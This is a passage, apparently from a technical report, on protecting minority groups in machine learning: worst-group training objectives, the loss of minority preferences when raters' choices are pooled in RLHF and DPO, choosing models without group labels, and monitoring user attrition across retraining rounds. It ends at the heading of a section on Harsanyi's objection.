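Larger networks generally needed less extra training in the catch-up experiments, but those experiments mostly measured training accuracy. Results on new data are less favourable to large models. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) analysed ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the parameters. They compared the gap in test error between two groups under a shared model with the gap when each group has its own model. If separate models have errors of 0.2 and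 0.3, and a shared model has errors of 0.2 and 0.5, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.3, a ratio of 3.

They call a ratio above 1 *bias amplification*. Unlike disparity amplification, it involves a single round of training and no departing users. Their theory predicts that it can occur even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading patterns. In their simulations, the ratio was generally above 1 for models with more parameters than training examples and below 1 for smaller models. It was about 1 with strong regularisation or short training, which they model as a larger penalty. As they reduced the penalty for the larger models, the ratio rose and then levelled off, so an intermediate setting may be best.

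A low ratio does not always mean the shared model is good for both groups. In a test with coloured digits, 5% of the labels for red digits and 25% of the labels for green digits were flipped. The shared network had a small gap between the colours, partly because the red examples helped it learn the green ones. But the ratio was also low because a network trained only on green digits did badly.

The theory assumes roughly normal data and models far simpler than most networks. It also requires estimates of each group's noise and features, so a developer with unlabelled groups cannot calculate the ratio. The results are still a reason to include smaller or more heavily regularised models among the candidates.

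### A model too small to memorise its data

A smaller model can restore the effect of the weights, but it does not tell the developer which difficult examples belong to a neglected group. Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to flag toxic comments in CivilComments, using 4,096 features based on the words in each comment. The training set has about 269,000 comments, far more than such a model can memorise. They measured worst-group accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, each defined by an identity that the comment mentions and whether the comment is toxic:

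| Objective | Group labels in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | No | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Average loss plus worst case | No | 89.9% | 18.5% |
| CVaR | No | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | No | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO plus worst case | Yes | 82.8% | 51.6% |

The objective in the second row had the highest average accuracy. It gives 40% of its weight to the average loss and 60% to a smoothed version of the highest loss in each batch. The smoothing is slight, so a comment with a loss 0.5 higher than another's gets about 150 times as much weight in the smoothed part. Most of the extra weight therefore goes to a few very difficult comments, whichever group they concern.

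Chen and colleagues removed comments with unusual combinations of words before training with this objective. The same filter made little difference to CVaR, chi-square DRO or average-loss training, so these outliers do not explain the low scores. The robust objectives did change the model, but without group labels the best of them reached only about half of group DRO's worst-group accuracy. The researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings, so a developer with no group labels might do worse.

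The type of model may matter more here than the objective. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model on CivilComments using only average-loss training and reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.6%, although they may have defined the groups differently and used group labels to choose the best epoch.

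## Training language models on preferences pooled from different users

A chatbot's language model can usually give many acceptable answers to the same prompt, so developers tune it on people's choices between answers. If they pool everyone's choices, a group with unusual preferences counts only in proportion to its share of the data, much as speakers with a minority accent do in a speech recogniser's average loss. But while speakers with different accents all want accurate transcripts, different groups of chatbot users may want incompatible answers.

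### How pooled comparisons become one reward

Tuning starts from a *reference model* that has already learned to follow instructions. People known as raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer fits a *reward model* that gives each answer a score r, usually by assuming that

probability of preferring A to B = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

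The developer fits a reward model to the users' pooled comparisons by minimising the average logistic loss, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the language model's own probabilities to the same comparisons. In theory, both methods lead to the same model.

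Suppose that 90% of raters prefer answer A and 10% prefer answer B. The reward model's best-fitting scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2, which correctly predicts that 90% of raters will choose A. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model favours A by 9^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, it gives A 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 3.5 billion to one, so tuning removes the disagreement that the reward model captured. Even a 60/40 split would lead the model to give A 98% of the time at this β. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it moves towards it.

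Some disagreement can be lost even earlier, when ratings are combined. If three raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority vote, B wins 2.8% of the pairs instead of 10%. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compares five ways of combining ratings, including keeping every individual rating, and points out that each makes a different assumption about disagreement.

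Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured the effect on a single reward model. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, and varied the mix. The last column below weights the two accuracies by the groups' shares of raters:

| Majority to minority raters | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
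| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance, yet its weighted average accuracy is slightly higher than at 1:1.

### What hidden context does to the reward

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything, such as a rater's income, that affects the rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats another.

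Pooling preferences can give the highest reward to an answer that is not the majority's first choice. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward. Without C in the comparisons, A would win. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked B last, A would win.

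Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to someone. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If reading about the grants lowers the benefit by 1 unit for 80% of students and raises it by 20 for the other 20%, the average gain is 3.2, but the comparisons show only that 80% prefer other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for anonymous preferences and shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

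*Distributional preference learning*, their proposed remedy, gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, each distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

probability of preferring A to B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context affects how people judge that answer. A summary measure, r², gives the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves.

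The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method therefore detected the mixture without labels. However, the disagreement came from two sets of instructions rather than two populations, and careless raters could presumably also lower r².

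A developer can also score each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so that an answer some raters strongly dislike gets a low score. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, one version of the reward model then scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

It is less clear that this would help the low-income students. If information about grants is worth −1 to most students and 20 to the rest, and other content is worth 0 to everyone, a cautious model withholds the information. Students would make the same choices if the information were worth 0 to everyone and other content were worth 1 to most students and −20 to the rest, but a cautious model would then provide the information. Comparisons between these two answers alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

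### Robust training with known groups

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to preference tuning by minimising the preference loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Every comparison needs a group label, which the developer also adds to the prompt.

The method was tested on Gemma-2B, a small language model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five training runs, it lowered the worst group's loss and raised its accuracy compared with the non-robust version. The model initially served the second and fifth groups worst. If the numbering follows the order above, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so a group can evidently be badly served for reasons other than its size.

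This test treated the most common answer in each country as the preferred one, so the method could protect Egyptians from being outnumbered by people in other countries but could not protect a minority within Egypt. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult to learn.

### Inferring the groups from raters' choices

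Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF does not need group labels, but it requires a record of which comparisons came from the same rater, and the developer must choose the number of groups. The method alternates between assigning each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each reward model to its assigned raters. It then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards.

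With 60 simulated raters in two groups, every rater was in the correct group after four iterations. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the tuned models' answers with the original model's on 50 instructions. In three tests, MaxMin-RLHF's answers won 56% to 60% of comparisons on the minority's preferences. Answers from models tuned with a single reward model, trained on a 10:1 mix, won only 45% to 46%.

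That contrast exaggerates MaxMin-RLHF's advantage, because the raters were evenly split when MaxMin-RLHF inferred the groups. A single reward model trained on an even mix had win rates of 52% to 54%. The results therefore do not show that the method can find a group that makes up one rater in eleven. Real raters are also likely to be less consistent than simulated ones.

The developer must also make the groups' rewards comparable. A group's choices between answers determine only the differences between scores, so its reward model would fit those choices equally well with 5 added to every score, but the addition could change which group appears worst off. One solution is to measure each group's reward relative to its reward for the original model's answers.

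### Robust versions that need no groups

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces two methods that use neither group labels nor rater identities. KLDPO gives each comparison a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ), and a smaller τ makes the weights more uneven. WDPO adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when an example changes slightly.

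In the 90/10 example, a comparison favouring B has a loss of 2.30 under the pooled reward, and one favouring A has a loss of 0.11. With τ = 1, KLDPO gives each comparison favouring B nine times as much weight as one favouring A, so the 10% minority gets half of the total weight. KLDPO would give the 10% the same weight if they were labelling mistakes.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a small model on preferences that gave 90% of the weight to expressing fear and 10% to anger. As they shifted the weight towards anger in testing, DPO's performance fell sharply, while both robust methods remained stable. This is good evidence that these methods are robust to a change in overall preferences, but the main results do not include accuracy for the worst-served group.

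Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, measured this for several methods. They sorted text from a dataset about emotions into six clusters, generated preferences with reward functions, and tested two small language models. These are the accuracies for the worst cluster, with the clusters in either the same proportions as in training or different ones:

| Method | Qwen 0.5B, same mix | Qwen 0.5B, changed mix | LLaMA 1B, same mix | LLaMA 1B, changed mix |
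|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8% | 76.2% | 86.2% | 83.4% |
| Dr.DPO, designed for noisy data | 81.4% | 77.1% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| WDPO | 84.1% | 78.9% | 84.2% | 80.9% |
| Group robust | 77.3% | 76.8% | 87.0% | 83.4% |

WDPO beats DPO on the Qwen model but does worse on the LLaMA model. Group robust training, which uses the cluster labels, is within a point of DPO in every column. Jian and Yang's method, which combines group weights with protection against changed prompts and flipped labels, reaches 85.1% and 81.7% on the Qwen model. The clusters consist of similar texts rather than people who share a preference, so these results are weak evidence about whether any of the methods can protect a minority of users.

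Other variants cover only part of the problem. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against a change in the prompts. This could help a group that asks unusual questions, but not one that asks the same questions as everyone else and wants different answers. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for errors in the preference probabilities, on the grounds that more data is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about what people prefer.

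### When no single answer suits both groups

A high loss in speech recognition usually means that the transcript is wrong, but in preference tuning it may mean only that a rater disagrees with the majority. The fitted model may look the same whether labels are wrong or raters disagree. Jian and Yang's method guards against flipped labels by assuming that up to a fraction ρ of them could be wrong. If all the recorded labels favour A and ρ is 0.1, the best difference between the scores for A and B is log 9. Ordinary training fits the same difference when 10% of raters really prefer B.

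Several comparisons from the same rater can help separate consistent preferences from random mistakes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a finding by Chidambaram and others that two-way comparisons may not be enough to separate hidden groups, and that richer feedback, such as choices among three answers, may be needed.

Even a perfectly identified group may have preferences that conflict with the majority's. In the 90/10 example, minimising the worst-group loss gives both answers the same score, so everyone gets their preferred answer half the time. In other cases, one response can satisfy both groups. Chakraborty and colleagues also simulated a majority that wanted positive film reviews and a minority that wanted short ones, and MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

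A language model can also give different answers to different people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims. A model with *Overton pluralism* presents a range of reasonable views in one answer, one with *steerable pluralism* adapts to a particular group or viewpoint, and one with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as the population does. A model tuned to give answer A billions of times as often as answer B meets none of these aims when a tenth of people prefer B.

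Several recent methods adapt the reward to the user:

- *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone's data, then continues training a version on the minority's comparisons. It needs group labels.
- *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains country-specific reward models only on comparisons that disagree with a global reward model, so that shared preferences do not take up the training data.
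- *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) scores each answer relative to the rewards typical of its own preference group.
- *P-GenRM* (2026) adapts its reward model to individual users. On PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, its accuracy was 65.3% averaged over examples and 65.2% averaged over groups of users. The close match suggests that it does not mainly serve large groups, but an average over groups can still hide one with low accuracy.

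Sometimes the prompt contains enough information to adapt the answer. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed votes from LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers. For the five most disputed pairs of models, preferences reversed between groups 42% to 47% of the time, mostly between English and non-English prompts. A developer can see a prompt's language without knowing anything else about the user.

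*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) found that tuning models to match a demographic group's opinions also changed how sycophantic they were on unrelated prompts, and that the change differed between groups. A developer who measured only how well the model matched each group's opinions would miss these changes.

### Whether the retention loop applies

The retention loop does not arise if the developer collects preferences from hired raters, because users who leave then do not change the data. The raters may still under-represent some groups from the start.

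Researchers have shown that language models can be trained on users' own feedback. *WildFeedback* (2024) builds preference data from the reactions users express in chatbot conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on simple positive feedback from real users, and in live tests the tuned model received more positive feedback. The paper left user retention for future work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and warned that training preference models on such ratings could create bad incentives. It did not state that Anthropic trains on them.

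For language models, the loop is still a hypothesis, because none of this establishes how often laboratories retrain their main models on user feedback, or whether badly served groups leave. *State of AI* (2026) tracked how many users of various language models returned in later months, but its retention charts compare models and cohorts rather than groups with different preferences. A limited search of research papers, which did not cover laboratories' own statements, found no study that measured whether particular groups leave a chatbot because its answers suit them badly.

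The 90/10 example shows what might happen if it were true. Suppose that 900 people who prefer A and 100 who prefer B join each month. People stay for another month with a probability of 95% if they always get their preferred answer, 85% if they never do, and 90% if they get it half the time. The user base then settles at these sizes:

| Model | Users who prefer A | Users who prefer B | Share who prefer B |
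|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 18,000 | 667 | 3.6% |
| Gives A and B equally often | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Adapts to each user | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |

Giving both answers equally often keeps the minority's share at 10% but nearly halves the total number of users. Adapting answers to each user keeps the most people from both groups, provided the model can identify what each person wants.

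Retraining the model that always gives A would not make its answers worse for the minority, who already never get B, but it would make the group harder to protect later. With the minority's original 10% share, CVaR at 10% would give A and B equal scores. Once the share has fallen to 3.6%, the same objective gives the minority only 36% of the weight, and with β = 0.1 the tuned model would choose A about 357 times as often as B.

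## Selecting a model and monitoring it without group labels

Every method for protecting unlabelled groups requires the developer to choose settings, such as the CVaR fraction, the extra weight for misclassified examples or the epoch at which to stop. Researchers usually choose these using group labels, even when they test methods that train without them. A developer without labels needs another way to choose a model, and must check after each retraining that the model is not driving anyone away.

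### How published comparisons choose their models

Park and colleagues compared 20 methods, some of which use no group labels in training. For each method, they tried random combinations of settings, kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy, and averaged the results of three runs with those settings. They also used worst-group accuracy to choose the checkpoint, the saved version of the model that is tested. Their summary lists average-loss training as using no group labels at any stage, yet they chose its checkpoint by worst-group accuracy too.

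Selecting every method with group labels was meant to treat them alike, which is reasonable for a comparison, but the results overstate what a developer without labels could achieve. Suppose a method's true worst-group accuracy varies randomly between checkpoints, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 20 checkpoints would reach about 79%, but a developer who could not tell them apart would get 70% on average. The ranking of methods might also change without labels, because methods with more settings or less stable training gain more from selection with labels.

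### Selecting without any labels

Average loss is the easiest measure to use but the least suitable. Liu and colleagues found that, on photographs, robust methods tuned on average accuracy can perform worse on the worst group than ordinary training does.

CVaR on held-out data is better, if the developer uses the same fraction for every candidate. It is an upper bound on the average loss of every group larger than that fraction, and it draws on many examples. With 10,000 held-out examples, CVaR at 10% averages the 1,000 highest losses, whereas a small labelled group might supply 50. Its main weakness is that it can fall while a minority's loss rises, if the highest losses belong to scattered members of the majority.

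Differences in confidence can also distort a comparison of models by CVaR. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 1% to the right answer in each of its worst cases, so its CVaR under the logistic loss is 4.6. If the developer makes all its predictions less confident, and the right answers in those cases get 10%, CVaR halves to 2.3 although the classifier makes the same mistakes. The developer should therefore calibrate every candidate model on held-out data before comparing them, or use a measure closer to what users notice, such as the word error rate of each recording.

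A developer can also infer groups from a model's errors or features and select on the worst of those. In the ProME paper, Wang and colleagues sorted published worst-group accuracies by how much group information each method used. These are some of the entries, with the best average among the methods that used labels only for selection or only in the validation data:

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
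|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% | 59.1% |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% | 83.1% |
| CnC | Selection | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% | 82.1% |
| ProME | Fitting the final layer and selection | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 87.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and selection | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 83.4% |

When group DRO uses the groups that XRM infers, its average is within a point of what it achieves with true group labels for every training example. Inferred groups therefore look promising, but the figures come from papers with different protocols. The groups in Waterbirds and CelebA also differ in conspicuous features, such as the background or the person's sex. Speakers with an unfamiliar accent may be harder to separate from people with bad microphones.

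### How noisy worst-group accuracy is

Labels for a few hundred examples may seem to solve the problem, but the resulting estimates are often too noisy to choose between models. If a model has a true accuracy of p on a group, and the developer has n independent examples from it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 50 examples at 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 5.7 percentage points. A measured accuracy of 80% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from about 69% to 91%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,600 examples.

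Several recordings from the same speaker provide less information than the same number from different people. If the 50 recordings come from five speakers, and errors on the same person's recordings have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 10.9 points. Labelling more people is therefore better than labelling more recordings of each person.

Taking the minimum over many groups adds a bias, because the lowest score usually belongs to a group that was unlucky as well as badly served. Suppose that a model is 80% accurate on every group, and the developer has 50 independent examples from each:

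| Number of groups | Average value of the lowest measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 74% |
| 16 | 70% |
| 144 | 64% |

This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose there are 16 groups, and model A is 80% accurate on all of them, while model B is 85% accurate on 15 and 72% on the other. A's true worst-group accuracy is 8 points higher. But its lowest measured accuracy averages 69.6%, compared with 70.7% for B, because A has 16 groups that could score badly by chance and B effectively has fewer. If the errors are independent, B scores higher 53% of the time, A scores higher 35% of the time, and they tie otherwise.

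Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, found a similar problem in simulations with known groups. They designed the data so that different settings minimised overall loss and worst-group loss, then tuned several algorithms on each measure. With 26,000 training points, tuning on worst-group loss reduced it. With 260 points, such tuning became unreliable, and one randomised algorithm, Sleeping Expert, had a higher worst-group loss than when tuned on overall loss. They recommend tuning on overall loss when validation data are scarce.

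The result shows that tuning for the worst group can backfire, but it did so outright for only one algorithm, on an artificial task. Selecting models by overall loss instead would restore the bias towards the majority. With a small labelled set, a better compromise is to shortlist candidates by held-out CVaR and use the labels only to reject clear failures. Fifty examples are usually enough to tell 55% accuracy from 80%, but too few to tell 78% from 82%.

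### Averaging over the worst few groups

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, propose selecting the model with the highest average accuracy across its few worst groups, which is less sensitive to one unlucky score than the accuracy of the single worst group. They applied artificial visual styles to photographs and made each class appear mostly in one style during training. Each combination of class and style is a group, so K classes and K styles give K² groups.

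Mussard and colleagues tested the proposal on a dataset of textures, with 50 runs per configuration, using a method that cuts all the groups to the same size before training. With at least 16 groups, selecting on the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave higher worst-group accuracy on test data than selecting on the single worst. They point out that the lowest group accuracy was often close to zero whatever the settings, so an automated search had little to guide it.

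With 64 groups, selecting on ordinary accuracy also did slightly better than selecting on the worst group. But the validation data in these experiments represented the styles evenly, so the minority groups counted for far more in ordinary accuracy than they would in a typical sample of users. The result is therefore not evidence for selecting on average accuracy in general.

Averaging can hide a group that is much worse off than the rest. The three lowest true accuracies average 80% for model A and 80.7% for model B, so a developer who measured them perfectly would still choose B, which neglects one group. The proposal suits a service with several badly served groups better than one with a single neglected group. It still requires group labels in the validation data.

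The same idea can guide methods that learn their settings during training. Shen and colleagues' method weights the validation groups to maximise the weighted loss, and they note that the weights could be capped. If no group can have more than a third of the weight, the weighted loss is the average loss of the three worst groups.

### What labelled validation data can add

A labelled set is also useful for refitting a model's final layer. To measure the value of separate data for this, Wang and colleagues kept the rest of the network fixed and refitted the layer on either training or validation examples, giving each group equal weight:

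| Dataset | Smallest training group | Refitted on training data | Refitted on validation data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 images | 73.80% | 92.48% | 18.68 points |
| CelebA | 1,387 images | 87.61% | 89.44% | 1.83 points |

These worst-group accuracies are averages over ten runs. Both versions used group labels, so the differences measure the value of labelled examples that the network has not already trained on, rather than the value of having labels at all. The gain on Waterbirds was probably large because the network had fitted the 56 images so closely that they no longer resembled new images from the same group. In further tests with coloured digits, the gap shrank towards zero as the smallest training group grew. A developer who labels a few dozen members of a rare group may therefore get more from those examples by keeping them out of the main training run.

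Refitting can remove most of the difference between models, so it also changes which checkpoint looks best. On CelebA, refitting a single saved checkpoint gave 86.9%, while refitting several checkpoints from fixed points in training and then choosing among them gave 89.3%. A developer who plans to refit should compare the models after refitting.

However, labels used to train or select a model cannot also provide an unbiased measure of its performance. Wang and colleagues refit the layer on the full validation set and rank the candidates on the same examples, while Shen and colleagues train most of the network to reduce the validation loss. Even using the labels only for selection inflates the winning score. If 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80% on a group, and their errors are independent, the best score on 50 examples will average about 90%. Candidates usually share many errors,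 which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

The developer should set aside a panel of labelled people for a final measurement and use their data for nothing else. Repeated retraining makes this harder, because each decision based on the panel fits the system a little more closely to its members. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem with public leaderboards, where repeated evaluation on one test set leads to overfitting. Replacing part of the panel every few rounds would limit this overfitting.

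### Obtaining a small labelled set

The most direct method is voluntary disclosure, in which the developer invites users to describe how they speak, what equipment they use and, if they wish, their background. If a group makes up 2% of users, finding 50 members takes about 2,500 answers, or 12,500 invitations if one person in five replies. Recruiting through community organisations takes less effort but may reach an unrepresentative part of the group. Some of the panel should come from outside the current user base, because people the service has already driven away will not see an invitation in the app.

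Annotators can instead label existing recordings. This works well for background noise or microphone quality and less well for identity, which a listener can only guess. Wrong guesses tend to hide disparities. If the model is 60% accurate on a group and 90% accurate on everyone else, but a fifth of the recordings labelled as the group's come from other people, the group's measured accuracy is 66%. Annotating the recordings with the highest losses would find members of a badly served group faster, but those recordings alone cannot show how accurate the model is for the group overall.

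In Europe, either route may involve sensitive data, because an accent can reveal someone's ethnic origin. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus extended the AI Act's permission to process such data beyond high-risk systems, so the maker of an ordinary dictation app may now be able to rely on it where strictly necessary. Besides the conditions described earlier, the Act's original provision required pseudonymised data and strict access controls, and barred passing the data to others. The provision supplements the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which still applies.

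The duty to delete the data once the bias has been corrected is hard to reconcile with repeated retraining, because the bias may return in a later model. A developer could keep the aggregate accuracy figures and collect a new sample when there is reason to check again. Explicit consent is a separate legal basis and probably suits a permanent panel better. In US lending, the exception for self-tests may allow something similar, but the lender would need legal advice on what the test may cover.

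### When the average improves because people have left

After release, the developer has a further problem, because ordinary performance measures cover only those who are still using the system. Suppose that a speech recogniser has 8,000 users with a loss of 0.10 and 2,000 with a loss of 0.90. By the next round, the second group has shrunk to 700 and the first has grown to 8,050. The retrained model is worse for both groups, with losses of 0.11 and 0.95:

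| Measure | First model, first round's users | New model, remaining users | New model, first round's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| CVaR at 20% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The average loss on current users falls by 0.08. The worse model raises it by 0.02, but the departures lower it by 0.10. CVaR is misleading too, because it halves when the badly served group no longer fills the worst fifth of users. Only the last column, which gives the new model's results on data from before the departures, shows that the service has become worse.

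### Checks for each retraining round

The developer can produce that last column by keeping a random sample of data from every round and never training on it. Before each release, they should compute average loss and CVaR on these samples for the new model, the model it will replace and the first model. The comparison with the first model matters because 20 successive 1% rises in loss, each small enough to dismiss as noise, add up to 22%. Plotting CVaR at several fractions also helps, since a small group may affect the worst 2% of losses long before the worst 20%.

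Old samples become less representative as vocabulary and equipment change. They can also lose the people they are meant to preserve if users who leave ask the company to delete their recordings. Recordings from new users' first sessions are a useful second source, because bad service has not yet had time to drive those people away. But if fewer members of the group sign up, this sample will also underrepresent the group.

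The developer should next check whether users with high losses leave more often. With 1,000 users in each band of losses, departure rates of 10% in the middle band and 14% in the highest would differ by nearly three standard errors. The bands should have fixed limits, such as a word error rate above 25%, because a band defined as "the worst tenth" always contains a tenth of users, however many have left. The developer should also track what happens to the people in each band. If the highest band shrinks from 1,000 users to 600, that is good if the other 400 now have lower error rates, but bad if 300 of them have left. A falling departure rate in that band does not by itself show improvement, since it may mean that only the most tolerant users remain.

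Changes in the mix of inputs can reveal that a group is leaving even when user counts don't. The developer can sort the first round's recordings into clusters and assign later recordings to the same clusters, using features from the same early model each time. If a cluster's share falls from 5% to 4% between two random samples of 10,000 independent recordings, the change is about 3.4 standard errors. With 20 clusters, about one will change by more than two standard errors by chance in a typical round, so the developer should look for larger or persistent falls. Seasonal habits, a marketing campaign or changes in how people speak to the system could also explain a fall, so someone should listen to recordings from the shrinking cluster.

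Logs don't record why people left, so the developer should contact a random sample of them each round, plus extra people whose last recorded losses were high. The developer can ask what they use now, whether errors affected their decision to leave, and whether they would record a few sentences for testing. It also helps to ask current users about errors for comparison, because people may complain about errors without leaving over them. If 30% of 200 respondents blame errors, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, but people who reply may differ from those who don't.

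If these checks point the same way, the developer should stop retraining only on current users until the cause is clear. Adding a separate part of the earlier data to the training set offers some immediate protection. In the example above, the badly served group supplies 8% of the new data but 20% of the old, so mixing equal amounts would raise its share to 14%.

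## What protection costs and when to use something else

If one model cannot serve two groups equally well, a robust objective raises the majority's loss to lower the minority's. Sometimes a small increase in the majority's loss lowers the minority's substantially. In other cases, almost everyone ends up worse off, or the developer could have avoided this tradeoff by spending money elsewhere.

### What the majority gives up

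Suppose that a speech recogniser trained on average loss serves an 80% majority and a 20% minority. The last three rows show what might replace it in different circumstances:

| Model | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on average loss | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.180 |
| Robust, where protection is cheap | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.184 |
| Robust, where protection is expensive | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.410 |
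| Larger model or more data | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.130 |

In one case, protection cuts each minority user's loss by 0.18 and raises the average by only 0.004. In another, it quadruples the majority's loss to cut the minority's by a tenth. Both are improvements under a robust objective, because both lower the worst-group risk. In the last row, neither group's loss rises, because the conflict came from a small model or a shortage of data.

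If the original model has the lowest possible average loss, protection cannot give the minority more in total than it takes from the majority. Each member of a minority with share s can therefore gain at most (1 − s)/s times what each majority member gives up, which is 4 times for a 20% group and 19 times for a 5% group. This ratio of gain to sacrifice is 3.6 for the more efficient protection and about 0.17 for the less efficient kind. It was about 0.6 in Peet-Pare and colleagues' test, where the 80% group lost 21 points of accuracy and the 20% group gained 13. If a developer with a labelled panel finds a ratio above the limit, the original model did not have the lowest average loss, perhaps because training stopped too early.

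A developer can avoid large increases in average loss that bring only small reductions in worst-group risk by minimising a mixture, (1 − c) × average loss + c × worst-group risk. If there are no group labels, CVaR can replace worst-group risk. In the example, protection that raises average loss by much less than it lowers worst-group risk gives a lower mixture than the original model whenever c is above about 2%, while protection that raises average loss by more than it lowers worst-group risk does so only when c is above 82%.

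### Rawls's case for the worst-off

Hashimoto and colleagues describe their method as directly applying the political philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, with predictive accuracy as the resource to share out. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. One of his answers, the *difference principle*, allows social and economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged".

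The main argument for the difference principle, under which the better-off gain only in ways that also benefit the worst-off, is reciprocity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. A society that maximises average welfare may instead ask the worst-off to accept losses so that others can prosper. By analogy, someone with a minority accent would have to put up with poor transcripts because better ones would slightly inconvenience a larger group.

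Rawls also claimed that his principle makes a society more stable. He expected people whose interests are sacrificed to become resentful and withdraw from public life. Hashimoto and colleagues adopt this claim, saying that minorities who benefit from the principle consent to the status quo and try to maintain it. In the retention loop, the counterpart to withdrawal is users leaving, which can be measured. But high retention would not have satisfied Rawls, because he distinguished stability that rests on people's sense of justice from stability that rests on hopelessness. An employee who keeps using a bad dictation tool because they cannot refuse it is closer to the second.

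Neither lowering the worst-group risk nor following the difference principle requires equality. Wang and colleagues' survey, however, expresses Rawlsian fairness as minimising the variance of the groups' average utilities. That would favour the robust model with the larger trade-off over the one with the smaller trade-off, because the gap between its groups is narrower.

### Harsanyi's objection

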